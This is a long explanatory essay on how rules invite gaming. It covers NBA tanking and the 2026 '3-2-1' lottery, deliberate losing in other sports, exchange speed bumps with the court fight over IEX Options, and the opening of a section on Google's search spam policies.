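New players join the league through an annual draft, in which teams take turns choosing. Letting the weakest team choose first should make the league more even, because that team gets the best newcomer. But the league judges weakness by results, so a team that can no longer reach the playoffs may improve its pick by losing. Tanking means losing on purpose, or fielding a weak team, to gain a later advantage. It is especially tempting in basketball, where a single star can make a team good for a decade. If only one team stops tanking, it hands the better pick to a rival, so widespread tanking is a degraded equilibrium.

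### The first lotteries as a natural experiment

Until 1984, the worst teams from the NBA's two conferences tossed a coin for the first draft pick. CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* recounts how the Houston Rockets won the toss in 1983 and then lost 17 of their last 22 games the next season. In one of those losses, they played Elvin Hayes, a veteran who averaged less than 13 minutes a game that season, for all 53 minutes. Houston won the toss again and drafted the future star Hakeem Olajuwon. For 1985, the league replaced the toss with a lottery that gave all seven teams outside the playoffs an equal chance of the first pick.

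The economists Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon used this change and a later one as a natural experiment in *Losing to Win*, which compares three seasons. In 1983–84, a team that was out of the playoffs could improve its pick by losing. In 1984–85, the equal lottery removed that reward. In 1989–90, the league began to give worse teams better odds, which restored the reward for losing.

Taylor and Trogdon adjusted for both teams' quality and which team was at home. In 1983–84, eliminated teams were about two and a half times as likely to lose as playoff-bound teams, according to Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*. In 1984–85 the difference was not statistically significant, and in 1989–90 eliminated teams were more than twice as likely to lose. These multiples presumably refer to odds, since a team that would normally lose half its games can't lose two and a half times as many.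 At the 1983–84 figure, such a team would lose about 71% of its games.

The comparison covers only three seasons, and the result for 1984–85 doesn't rule out a small amount of tanking. But eliminated teams are bad every year, so their weakness alone can't explain why the effect disappeared when the reward was removed and returned when it was restored. Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010), in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited*, extended the comparison to every game from 1977 to 2007 and also found signs of intentional losing.

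### Why the league kept changing the odds

The equal lottery could pass over the teams that most needed help. Golden State dropped from second in the draft order to seventh in 1985, and New York dropped from first to fifth a year later. In 1987 the league limited the draw to the first three picks, so that the worst team could pick no lower than fourth, and in 1990 it weighted the odds in favor of the worst teams. Orlando, which had won exactly half its games, won the 1993 lottery with one ball out of 66. Other teams were furious, and the league raised the worst team's chance of getting the first pick to 25%.

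The table shows each team's chance of the first pick under the main versions of the lottery, including the one that starts in 2027.

| First draft under the rule | Worst team | Fifth-worst team | Best team in the lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1990 | 16.7% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 25% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 14% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| 2027 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 2.7% |

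The league has moved back and forth between helping weak teams and removing the incentive to lose, and it can't fully achieve both. In 2021 Evan Munro and Martino Banchio proved that a league can't use end-of-season records to help weak teams without sometimes rewarding a loss, according to Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?*. Suppose two eliminated teams have the same record before their last games. If the team that finishes lower gets the better pick, both have a reason to lose. The league can remove that reason by ignoring the order in which they finish, but then the draft no longer helps the weaker team.

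A league can reduce the conflict by basing the draft order on something other than a single season's final record. Munro and Banchio suggested setting the order earlier in the season, before teams give up on the playoffs, though NBA officials feared that some teams would then tank from the first game. The WNBA combines results from two seasons, which makes losing in one season less valuable.

### The 2019 odds

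Starting in 2013, the Philadelphia 76ers traded away their established players and lost for several seasons to collect high draft picks. CBS Sports suggests that television revenue made this affordable. By 2012–13 the league's national television contracts paid over $940 million a year, so teams depended less on selling tickets to people who wanted to see them win.

The league proposed flatter odds in 2014, but only 17 of the 30 team representatives on its board voted for them, and the change needed 23. A milder version passed in 2017 and took effect with the 2019 draft. It gave the three worst teams the same chance of the first pick and used the lottery to assign the top four picks instead of the top three.

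CBS Sports argues that this spread tanking to mediocre teams, because every place from fourth-worst to thirteenth-worst had better odds than before. But the temptation to lose depends on how much a team gains by dropping one more place. Dropping from fourth-worst to third-worst added 3.7 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick before the change and 1.5 after it. For a drop from tenth-worst to ninth-worst, the gain rose from 0.6 points to 1.5. By this measure, the reform reduced the temptation for the seven worst teams and increased it for the ninth-worst team and those ranked above it.

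The first season under the new odds looked promising. In the second half of 2017–18, the six worst teams had used increasingly poor combinations of their available players. This pattern disappeared in 2018–19, even though the reward for losing was probably higher because the 2019 draft had better prospects. However, this comparison covers only two seasons.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (2026) estimates how evenly matched NBA teams were from 2004–05 to 2023–24, and finds that the league switched between a more even state and a more stratified one both before and after the reform. In January 2026, NBA executive Evan Wasch told The Ringer (2026) that the league's earlier reforms had improved competitive incentives. After that season's mid-February break, however, five teams won less than 18% of their games, the most teams ever to do so.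 CBS Sports cites a count in which nine tanking teams won 12 of their 179 games against the other 21 teams.

The odds were probably not the only cause. The 2026 draft had unusually good prospects, and changes to players' contracts had made it harder to sign stars in other ways, so teams depended more on the draft.

The NBA has had more success with a simpler incentive. Players used to avoid long shots at the end of a quarter because a miss hurt their shooting statistics. In 2025–26 the league stopped counting these misses against them, and players took the shot on 94% of opportunities, up from 58%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026). This change made nobody worse off, whereas a lottery reform that lowers one team's chances has to raise another's.

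### How the "3-2-1" lottery works

On 28 May 2026 the league's board approved a new lottery by 29 votes to 1. The lottery uses 37 balls to assign the first 16 picks among 16 teams. Hoops Rumors lists each team's number of balls and chance of getting the first pick. The table's last column follows from the number of balls, assuming the league redraws whenever a team comes up twice.

| Finish | Teams | Balls each | First pick | Top-four pick |
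| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% | 22% |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst | 7 | 3 | 8.1% | 32% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% | 22% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% | 12% |

Under the 2019 odds, the worst team had a 52% chance of a top-four pick. It now has a 22% chance, ten percentage points lower than the fourth-worst team. A team in the bottom three therefore has a reason to win enough games to finish above it, and a team in the middle of the group of seven gains nothing by losing.

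The three worst teams can't pick lower than twelfth, while the others can drop to sixteenth. Without that floor, a team with two balls would pick about ninth on average and a team with three about seventh, and the floor only narrows that gap.

The plan hurts teams that are bad without trying to lose. Justin Olmanson of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln told Scientific American that the plan would ensure that the bottom three really are the weakest teams. If no team wants to finish there, the teams that do are the ones that most need a good pick, but they have worse odds than better teams.

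### Why a team might prefer eleventh place

The new rules also reward teams for missing the play-in tournament, in which the teams from seventh to tenth in each conference compete for the last two playoff places. The winner of the game between seventh and eighth takes one place, and the loser plays the winner of the game between ninth and tenth for the other. The eleventh-placed team misses the tournament but gets three lottery balls, unless it is one of the three worst teams in the league.

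Suppose each play-in game is a coin toss. A team's prospects then look like this:

| Finish in conference | Chance of reaching the playoffs | Lottery balls on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seventh or eighth | 75% | 0.5 |
| Ninth or tenth | 25% | 2 |
| Eleventh | 0% | 3 |

A team that drops from tenth to eleventh gives up a 25% chance of the playoffs and gains one lottery ball, so it does better by losing if it values a playoff place at less than four balls. A team that drops from eighth to eleventh gives up a 75% chance and gains 2.5 balls, so it does better by losing only if it values a place at less than about 3.3 balls. The temptation is therefore strongest in tenth place. It may be even stronger in practice, because the tenth-placed team plays away from home and would probably win less than half the time.

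The extra ball adds 2.7 percentage points to a team's chance of the first pick. Under the 2019 odds, a team near this line typically gained about one point by dropping a place. The reform removed the reward for finishing last but increased the reward for dropping a place near this line. Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, calls eleventh in the conference the best place to finish. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects tanking to shift to teams higher in the standings that could reach the play-in but choose to miss it.

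When the league introduced the lottery, with equal odds, Bob Ferry, who ran the Washington team, was already warning that teams with no realistic hope of a title might prefer to miss the playoffs. Dallas did something similar in 2023, when it tanked its last two games while it could still have reached the play-in. It did so mainly to keep a pick that it would have owed another team if the pick had fallen too low in the draft order. Teams often attach such conditions to the picks they trade. The new rules forbid these conditions only for picks 12 to 15, so some teams will still have a reason to lose.

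### Penalties and an expiry date

The league can now punish tanking by cutting a team's lottery odds or moving its pick, as well as by fining it. The maximum fine is reportedly $10 million, according to theScore. In February 2026 the league had fined Utah $500,000 for leaving two of its best players out of the fourth quarter of two games. Utah then received the second pick in the draft, which is probably worth far more than the fine. A team would find it much harder to accept a penalty that makes its pick worse as a business expense.

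Tanking is still hard to distinguish from ordinary management. Utah won one of the two games for which the league fined it. A team out of contention has good reasons to rest injured players and give young ones experience, and a team that slides from tenth to eleventh in March can offer the same explanations. The new powers may deter open tanking but not subtler methods.

The new lottery applies only to the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts. The board must vote to extend or replace it before the 2030 lottery, according to WTOP's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery*. An expiry date makes it harder for a bad repair to survive through inertia. In 2014, 13 teams blocked a change to the odds that a majority wanted. If an extension also needs 23 votes, eight teams could end the new lottery.

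But three drafts provide little evidence. A lucky draw or an unusually strong draft class could decide the vote, and it takes years to see whether better picks have made weak teams strong. Teams can also plan around the date. A team that starts rebuilding in 2028 may reasonably expect its worst seasons to fall under different rules.

Memphis cast the only vote against the plan, probably because it has a claim on Utah's 2027 pick. Under the new rules, a team's pick can't land in the top five three years in a row, even if another team now owns it. Utah picked fifth in 2025 and second in 2026, so the league will move its 2027 pick down to sixth if it comes up any higher.

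### The first weeks of 2026–27

Before the season, bookmakers' predictions of each team's wins pointed to a more even league (Bellus, 2026, *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*). An eighth of the way through the season, Bennett thought the new odds might be working but that it was too early to tell (2026, *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league*). By 1 December, Engelmann thought more teams were trying to win than in recent years. Orlando Magic Daily reports that few teams seem willing to sell players, as one would expect if fewer had given up on the season (2026, *New NBA lottery system may give Orlando Magic an unexpected advantage*).

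This is weak evidence, because most tanking happens after the new year. The best test will come in March and April, when teams near tenth place know how much they stand to gain. Even then, a drop in tanking wouldn't prove that the rules worked. CBS Sports predicted before the vote that tanking would decline anyway, because the next few drafts looked weak and several tanking teams were ready to start winning.

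A better test would compare teams that still own their next draft pick with teams that have traded theirs away and so gain nothing by losing. If the teams that own their picks improve more from earlier seasons, the lottery is the more likely cause. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since teams that trade their picks are often the ones trying hardest to win.

### Tournaments with a reason to lose

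A tournament can also reward losing if a lower place leads to an easier opponent. At the 2012 Olympics, a Chinese and a South Korean pair in women's doubles badminton played each other after both had qualified for the quarter-finals. The loser would avoid another strong Chinese pair until the final, so both tried to lose. When a second South Korean pair saw this, it tried to lose its own match against an Indonesian pair. Officials disqualified all four pairs for not trying. Kendall and Lenten suggest drawing the quarter-finals only after the group matches end, so that players would gain nothing by losing.

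Some formats have backfired because their designers considered only the ordinary case. The qualifiers for the 1994 Caribbean Cup required every match to have a winner. If the scores were level, the first goal in extra time ended the match and counted double. Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals to qualify, and led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. With little time to score again, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal, which made it 2–2 and gave the team up to 30 more minutes to score a goal worth two.

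Grenada then tried to score in either goal, since a 3–2 loss would also have qualified it. Barbados had to defend both goals until the end of normal time, then scored in extra time and went through. FIFA, football's governing body, did not punish Barbados, because the team had pursued the best result the rules allowed. The rule was never used again. Kendall and Lenten point out that the organizers could have found the problem beforehand by working through how close matches might end.

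FIFA took a different view four years later, when Indonesia and Thailand met in a match that neither had much reason to win, because the winner would face the hosts, Vietnam, in the semi-final. After an Indonesian player deliberately scored an own goal, FIFA banned him from international football for life and fined both teams $40,000 for violating the spirit of the game. Barbados had scored its own goal to try to win its match, whereas Indonesia was trying to lose. An official with discretion can draw that distinction when the intent is this obvious, but it rarely is in an 82-game season.

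### Repairs that changed the wrong part of the match

Several repairs in Kendall and Lenten's survey encouraged the play they were supposed to reduce. Football's "golden goal" rule ended extra time as soon as one team scored, and was meant to reduce penalty shoot-outs. But a team that conceded could no longer equalize, so attacking became riskier and both sides defended. Extra time produced fewer goals and more shoot-outs, and FIFA eventually dropped the rule.

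The National Hockey League made a similar mistake with tied games. From 1999–2000 it gave a point to a team that lost in overtime, so that teams would attack there instead of protecting a tie. Overtime became more exciting. But a game that ended in regulation was worth two points between the teams, while one that went to overtime was worth three. Two teams that were tied near the end of regulation could share an extra point by playing safe, and more games went to overtime.

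Australian football's faster restart, which probably encouraged defenders to concede behinds on purpose, fits the same pattern. The 2009 repair bans the tactic unless an opponent is putting the defender under immediate pressure. A sharp threshold in the draft rules can also distort a single match. In the last round of 2007, Melbourne and Carlton each had four wins, and the winner would lose its chance of an extra early draft pick. Carlton stood to get the first pick in the draft by losing. It lost by 31 points in a match with little defending, and some fans reportedly cheered for the other side. The NBA's new lottery also has a threshold, so two teams on the edge of the play-in could face a similar incentive if they met on the last day of a season.

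Tennis found a repair that worked better. When a player withdraws from a major tournament at the last minute, someone who lost in the final qualifying round takes the place. It used to go to the highest-ranked loser, who could be almost certain of getting in. In 2005 the injured American Justin Gimelstob planned to withdraw from his last qualifying match at Wimbledon. Officials suggested that he play at least one game, because losing would probably still get him in, and it did. Since 2006 the major tournaments have drawn lots among the four highest-ranked losers, which cuts the highest-ranked loser's chance to 25% if one place is free. Tennis could accept a random draw more easily than the NBA because the spare place, unlike a high draft pick, was never meant to help the weakest.

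## Speed bumps on exchanges: before-and-after studies and regulators' rulings

The race for speed between trading firms is hard to observe because an exchange's ordinary data show only the orders that traded and the prices that traders posted, not the messages that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's own message records for 43 days in 2015, which include those late messages.

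### How often firms race, and what it costs

For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest companies, a race took place about once a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading, Zhu recounts in *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*. The top three firms accounted for 55% of the wins and 66% of the losses, and the top six for 82% and 87%, according to Le Moign (2024) in *Securing Passive Liquidity*.

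The same firms therefore win most of the races and lose most of them. The London study put the races' cost to other investors at 0.0042% of the value traded, the basis for the worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year. It also calculated that eliminating races would cut investors' trading costs by 17% if market makers passed on the whole saving.

Bad weather provides some direct evidence. A few firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and storms sometimes cut the link. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study by Shkilko and Sokolov that found spreads narrowed when this happened. Storms are a better natural experiment than most rule changes because they come and go many times and have little to do with share prices. However, they remove the very fastest firms' advantage without changing the exchange's rules.

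Making trading faster for everyone seems to do little for investors. Zhu examined two American exchanges that moved to a faster trading platform in 2017 and 2018, and found no significant change in trading costs.

### Four speed bumps

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) studied a speed bump in Canada. Zhu studied two in the United States, and Le Moign studied one in Germany. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

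| Exchange | Start | Delay | What escapes the delay | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSX Alpha | September 2015 | 1–3 ms, random | Large posted orders, for a higher fee | A rival exchange with similar fees |
| IEX | August 2016 | 0.35 ms | Price updates that IEX makes itself, on hidden orders | Stocks that joined a few days later, and stocks that IEX rarely traded |
| NYSE American | July 2017 | 0.35 ms | The same kind of update | Stocks that it rarely traded |
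| Eurex (French share options) | June 2019 | 3 ms | Everything except orders that take a posted price | Similar options on Euronext in Paris |

The studies measure more than the quoted spread, which is the gap between the best displayed buying and selling prices. Suppose an investor buys a share for 10.02 when the midpoint between those prices is 10.00, and a few seconds later the midpoint has risen to 10.015. The investor paid 2 cents more than the original midpoint, a cost economists call the effective spread. The market maker sold the share for 10.02 and it is now worth 10.015, so the market maker keeps half a cent and has lost the other 1.5 cents to the price move. A speed bump that protects market makers should reduce that loss, but investors gain only if market makers then charge less.

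### IEX and its imitator

IEX had delayed orders since it opened as a private trading venue in 2013. In August 2016 it joined the national system, in which no exchange may trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. Zhu's study and the others on IEX therefore measure what happened when the rest of the market had to take account of the prices displayed on an exchange with a speed bump.

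IEX added stocks to the system by the first letter of their trading symbols. Apart from ten that joined early, stocks with symbols starting with Y and Z joined on 29 August, V to X on 31 August, and A to U on 2 September. A symbol's first letter has nothing to do with how the stock trades, so the order was as good as random. But most stocks joined on the last day, after which no comparison group remained. Zhu's first estimate therefore rests largely on comparing August with early September.

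By that estimate, the effective spread fell across the whole market while the quoted spread did not change significantly. Zhu also found that effective spreads fell more for stocks that IEX traded heavily than for stocks it rarely traded, both on IEX and elsewhere. The direction of the market-wide change is more believable than its size, because Zhu reports a fall of 0.82 percentage points when the average effective spread was only about 0.4% of the share price to begin with.

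Two other studies of IEX also found that spreads narrowed. Le Moign reports that Hu (2019) found that quoted and effective spreads fell by about 3%, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain for a similar result. All three studies concern the same exchange, so they are not independent tests. IEX also handled less than 2% of trading at the time, and its exemption covered only hidden orders. Protecting those orders could lower what investors actually pay, but it is harder to see why it would narrow the quotes displayed at every other exchange.

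NYSE American copied the delay the next year, after its parent company had strongly opposed IEX's application. Effective spreads on NYSE American fell somewhat for the stocks it traded most, but Zhu found no significant improvement in the wider market. The exchange moved to a faster platform on the day it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

Zhu suggests several reasons why the copy did less. NYSE American, unlike IEX, rents out space beside its computers, and firms that rent it may be able to get around the delay. NYSE American also did not adopt IEX's software, which is meant to detect when a price is about to change. The delay may also be long enough for IEX but too short for NYSE American, because it has to give information from other exchanges time to arrive. NYSE American's computers are about 55 kilometres from Nasdaq's, twice as far as IEX's are.

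### TSX Alpha and the disappearing quotes

The Canadian speed bump had an exemption that market makers could use to avoid large investors as well as snipers. Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares, and Alpha and three other exchanges each have 1,000 on offer at the best price. The fund's broker sends an order to each exchange at the same time, and the three orders sent to the other exchanges trade immediately. A fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that a large investor is buying, and has at least a millisecond to cancel its offer before the fourth order gets through the delay.

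If the delay were fixed, the broker could send the order to Alpha a little earlier, so that all four arrived together. The broker can't do this when the delay is random.

Chen and colleagues measured how often such quotes disappeared. Before the change, buyers and sellers whose large orders used up the best price traded 85% of the shares displayed at Alpha. Afterward they traded 34%, so the pension fund would have received about 340 of its 1,000 shares there. Trades that used a single exchange and left the best price in place grew from 18% to 46% of Alpha's volume. These probably came mostly from small investors, whose orders are safer for a market maker to fill.

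On the same day, Alpha began paying traders who take a posted price and charging those who post one. To separate the effect of these fees from that of the speed bump, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, a rival with nearly identical fees and no speed bump. When no exempt orders were waiting on Alpha, market makers' profits on the two exchanges did not differ significantly. When exempt orders were waiting, profits were about half a cent per share higher on Alpha, after allowing for conditions on CX-2. This is strong evidence that the exemption, not the fees, produced the advantage.

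Market makers' profits on Alpha rose by 1.23 cents per share, but investors did not share in the gain, and the effective spread there widened by 0.58 cents. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How speed bumps are curbing high frequency traders*, Thomas Ruf, who co-wrote the study, explains why competition did not narrow the spread. A market maker with the best price in the country receives orders first, so it gets no warning from trades elsewhere. It therefore does better by matching other exchanges' prices than by beating them. Alpha showed the market's best price 36% of the time after the change, down from 60%.

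The other exchanges were left with more of the large orders that Alpha's market makers avoided. Market makers on those exchanges lost an extra 0.21 to 0.31 cents per share to price moves and recovered part of it through wider spreads. Slower market makers on Alpha earned 0.65 cents per share less than slow ones on CX-2. They could not react within a millisecond or so, so the exemption was of little use to them.

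Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a later study by Anderson and colleagues (2022) with a more favourable result. It found that Alpha's redesign slightly lowered effective spreads across the market and increased the number of shares on offer, but it did not separate the effect of the speed bump from that of the new fees. Chen and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for the whole market than for Alpha itself. CX-2 lost small orders to Alpha, so it can't serve as an unaffected comparison for the whole market. Chen and colleagues used American stocks to check that worldwide conditions did not explain the higher costs, which helps but doesn't rule out other Canadian causes.

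### Eurex and options

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. Its value changes with the share price, so a market maker may have to update its quotes on many options whenever one share moves. Eurex's speed bump gives market makers 3 milliseconds to do this for options on French shares.

In the two months after the speed bump began, quoted spreads fell on Eurex compared with Euronext. Le Moign reports the fall as 15.9%, but the regression result is 0.0159, or 1.6 percentage points. That is about a tenth of the average spread, which was around 16% of an option's price. Fast trading also declined on Eurex by a rough measure, the number of trades within 10 microseconds of each other.

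The subtraction assumes that the bump did not affect Euronext. If some fast firms moved there, or if market makers there had to match Eurex's better prices, the comparison is wrong. Le Moign therefore ran a second test, using options on shares that only Euronext covered as the benchmark. For options on shares that both exchanges covered, spreads fell by 8.5 percentage points on Eurex and 7.2 on Euronext.

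Le Moign concludes that the bump helped both exchanges. But these falls are about half the average spread, and they are nearly as large on the exchange without a bump. An unrelated change in the benchmark options, which covered only about 25 shares, seems a more likely explanation. Options available only on Eurex are a cleaner test because no rival exchange could affect the result. Their spreads did not change significantly, but that group is also small, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

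Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that the French financial regulator also found narrower spreads on both exchanges. The regulator studied the same event, so the doubt about Euronext remains. By February 2022 Eurex had extended the speed bump to all its share and index options, so it was evidently satisfied. But an exchange can be pleased with a rule that attracts market makers even if investors elsewhere don't benefit.

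### Why the results differ

A market maker can use extra time to avoid trading with a sniper or with a pension fund. On Alpha it could avoid both, because it could see part of a large order trade on other exchanges before the rest arrived. This was probably less of a problem on Eurex. The average option that traded there on a given day changed hands only two or three times, so market makers got news mainly from the share price. Investors also did more than half of their trading, by volume, in large blocks outside the public order book, where the speed bump did not apply.

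IEX leaves less to the market maker's judgement. Its software changes a price only when it detects certain movements on other exchanges, and its delay is a third of Alpha's minimum. But a large order can also set off such movements, so the protection can affect traders who are not snipers.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps narrow spreads on the exchange that adopts them, but the effect on the whole market is unknown. Their conclusion about spreads seems too strong if it includes Alpha, where spreads widened. Their caution about the whole market is fair, since most speed bumps so far have been on small exchanges or coincided with other changes.

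Exchanges also have reason to worry about losing business. Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from almost 15% to about 4% in the week after the change, and had recovered only to 8–9% by December. IEX grew slowly, from about 1% of American trading to 3% in five years. In Budish, Lee and Shim's model, an exchange that ended sniping completely would attract all the trading. IEX's slow growth doesn't refute that, because its speed bump prevented only some sniping.

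### Two exchanges that abandoned a repair

Aquis, a European share-trading platform, went further than a delay in February 2016 and banned firms that trade with their own money from taking posted prices. A study by Qu, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite, found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11%, the number of shares at the best price doubled, and other exchanges were not harmed. Aquis later lifted the ban, saying that trading had eventually become harder and slower without those firms. Its chief executive, Alasdair Haynes, said clients now cared more about fast execution than about being picked off. Qu's figures may be right for the period they cover but leave out harm that took longer to appear.

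In March 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange did the reverse of the batch-auction proposal, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. The switch is a limited test of the proposal for two reasons. It came during the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so a simple comparison of spreads before and after would mix the effects of the switch with those of the turmoil. Five seconds is also 50 times the interval that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested. Even if Taiwan's investors gained from continuous trading, much shorter auctions might have served them just as well.

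### What the SEC allowed and refused

The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016, saying this would promote competition and innovation. Opponents had argued that IEX's delay of 350 millionths of a second was too long to ignore. Other exchanges would have to respect IEX's prices, and a price might be gone by the time an order reached IEX. Charles Jones, a finance professor, warned that the speed bump could make shares harder to trade. In Zhu's data, neither total trading nor IEX's share of it fell in the following weeks.

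Canada's regulator was more cautious with Alpha, approving its speed bump only on condition that traders could ignore Alpha's prices. Chen and colleagues found that the condition made little difference, because brokers must still seek the best result for their clients and kept sending orders to Alpha.

The SEC hesitated to allow speed bumps that openly favour market makers. Its staff approved the Chicago Stock Exchange's plan on 18 October 2017, but the commissioners suspended the approval eight days later. In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe, a large exchange group, to delay incoming orders on its EDGA exchange by 4 milliseconds while letting market makers cancel their orders without delay. The SEC called the plan discriminatory and said Cboe had not shown that it would benefit the market. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, also objected that such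 bumps favour select traders.

Later that year the SEC approved an IEX order type called D-Limit, which gave displayed orders similar protection to hidden orders. When IEX's software predicts that the market price will move against a D-Limit order, it automatically changes the order's price. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trading firm, challenged the approval in court.

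Under both D-Limit and the EDGA plan, a posted price could change before a delayed order reached it. But EDGA's market makers would have had more than ten times as long to act and, like Alpha's, could have cancelled their quotes for any reason. With D-Limit, the exchange's software decides, and only when it detects a likely price change. Given the Canadian results, it is sensible to treat the two differently.

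The federal appeals court in Washington upheld D-Limit in 2022. It accepted the SEC's view that latency arbitrage works "less like an actual trade than a surcharge" on other traders.

### The dispute over IEX Options

IEX then proposed an options exchange with the same delay. Suppose a market maker there offers an option for 2.00, and the underlying share starts to rise. The option's price begins to change on other exchanges, and a sniper sends IEX an order to buy at 2.00. While the order travels through 38 miles of coiled cable, IEX's software compares quotes on eleven other exchanges. If those quotes indicate that 2.00 is about to be out of date, the software cancels or changes the offer before the sniper's order arrives.

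The SEC approved the exchange on 18 September 2025, and Citadel asked a court to overturn the decision. Citadel had already told the SEC that the plan was an "unprecedented quote-canceling scheme" (Perera, 2025, *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*). IEX replied that Citadel was repeating "failed arguments" from the D-Limit case (Global Trading, *IEX*).

This time Citadel went to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers its Miami headquarters. Many opponents of federal agencies expect a more favorable hearing there than in Washington, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for financial regulation, filed a brief supporting the SEC.

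The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) lists Citadel's five arguments. Citadel denied that latency arbitrage exists in options markets. It said that IEX's software would not target the practice accurately, and that other exchanges should not have to respect prices that could vanish in this way. It also argued that the exchange would discriminate unfairly and burden competition. At the April hearing, Citadel's lawyer Eugene Scalia said the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

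The SEC considered the problem especially acute in options. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with 11,000 stocks, and one move in a stock's price can make hundreds or thousands of option quotes out of date. Market makers supply more than 99% of the open orders and quotes. Options investors also have fewer alternatives, because options trade only on exchanges, while stocks can trade elsewhere. IEX added that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in ten years.

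On 29 May 2026 the court rejected all five of Citadel's arguments. It found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's software targets it accurately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). Under the substantial-evidence standard, the SEC needed adequate grounds for its decision but did not have to prove that the new exchange will narrow spreads.

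There is still little evidence for that. The $5 billion estimate the court cited comes from share trading. The wider options spreads that IEX reports could have other causes, and IEX has a business to promote. Citadel has an interest too, since it handles about 30% of American trading in share options and would presumably lose some of its advantage if slower market makers were protected. The closest precedent is Eurex, where the bump was more than eight times as long and the results were mixed.

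Citadel's complaint that quotes vanish is worth testing, even though it failed in court. OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, announced on 5 October that it would clear and settle trades for IEX Options. Once there are enough trades, researchers could use Chen and colleagues' method to measure how much of a posted quote disappears when a large investor tries to trade. They should also check spreads on other exchanges, in case IEX's market makers leave the riskier orders to their rivals.

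## Search spam: what measurements show about Google's rules

Economists could count the races between trading firms in London because they had the exchange's message records. Google publishes no comparable record of how it ranks pages, so outsiders who want to know whether its rules against search spam work have to run searches and judge the results themselves. Good measurements cover only a few years, though search spam is nearly as old as the web.

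### Keywords, links and mass-produced pages

Search engines in the mid-1990s ranked a page largely by how often it contained the words a person had typed. Website owners therefore repeated popular words, sometimes in white text on a white background so readers wouldn't notice. PageRank, which scores a page by the links to it, made this less useful because owners can't get links from other sites as easily as they can change their own pages.

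Site owners then began to buy links, trade them and post them in the comment sections of blogs. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) lists several early repairs. One was the "nofollow" attribute, which blogs could add to every link in their comments so that search engines would ignore it. Another, TrustRank, starts from a small set of sites that people have checked and passes trust along their links, so a ring of spam sites that link only to one another gets almost none.

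In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an update that lowered the ranking of sites with manipulated links. Some site owners worried that a rival could now harm them by buying bad links to their site. Later that year Google let owners disown unwanted links. In 2016 it changed Penguin, which now mostly ignores bad links and no longer demotes the sites that receive them.

Companies known as content farms exploited the way Google matched pages to searches by publishing thousands of cheap articles, each aimed at a common search. With its Panda update of February 2011, Google judged the quality of a site as a whole, so a mass of poor articles could lower the rankings of the site's other pages. Google said the update noticeably changed the results of about 12% of American searches.

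Once a site's overall standing affects the ranking of each page, however, a poor page can rank well by being on a good site. Two of the policies Google announced in 2024 deal with people who buy such sites or rent space on them.

| Tactic | Signal it exploits | Main repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating keywords | Words on the page | Ranking by links (1998) |
| Buying or trading links | Links from other sites | Penguin (2012) |
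| Mass-producing pages | Match between a page and a search | Panda (2011), scaled content policy (2024) |
| Buying or renting a trusted site | Reputation of the whole site | Expired domain and site reputation policies (2024) |

None of the older tactics has disappeared. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) says link spam is probably still the most common forbidden tactic. It values the search optimization industry at $80 billion and cites a study of more than 250,000 search results that classed 58% as certainly optimized. Much optimization is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title, so the 58% figure doesn't measure spam.

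### Judging why someone made a page

Google (2024) announced three new spam policies on 5 March. The first covers expired domain abuse, in which people buy a lapsed web address and use its old reputation to rank poor content. Google's example is a former medical site that now hosts casino pages. Nieman Lab (2024) describes a spammer who took over the address of the *Online Journalism Review* in 2013 and filled it with links to products. The policy still allows a new owner to use an old address for an original site that serves readers.

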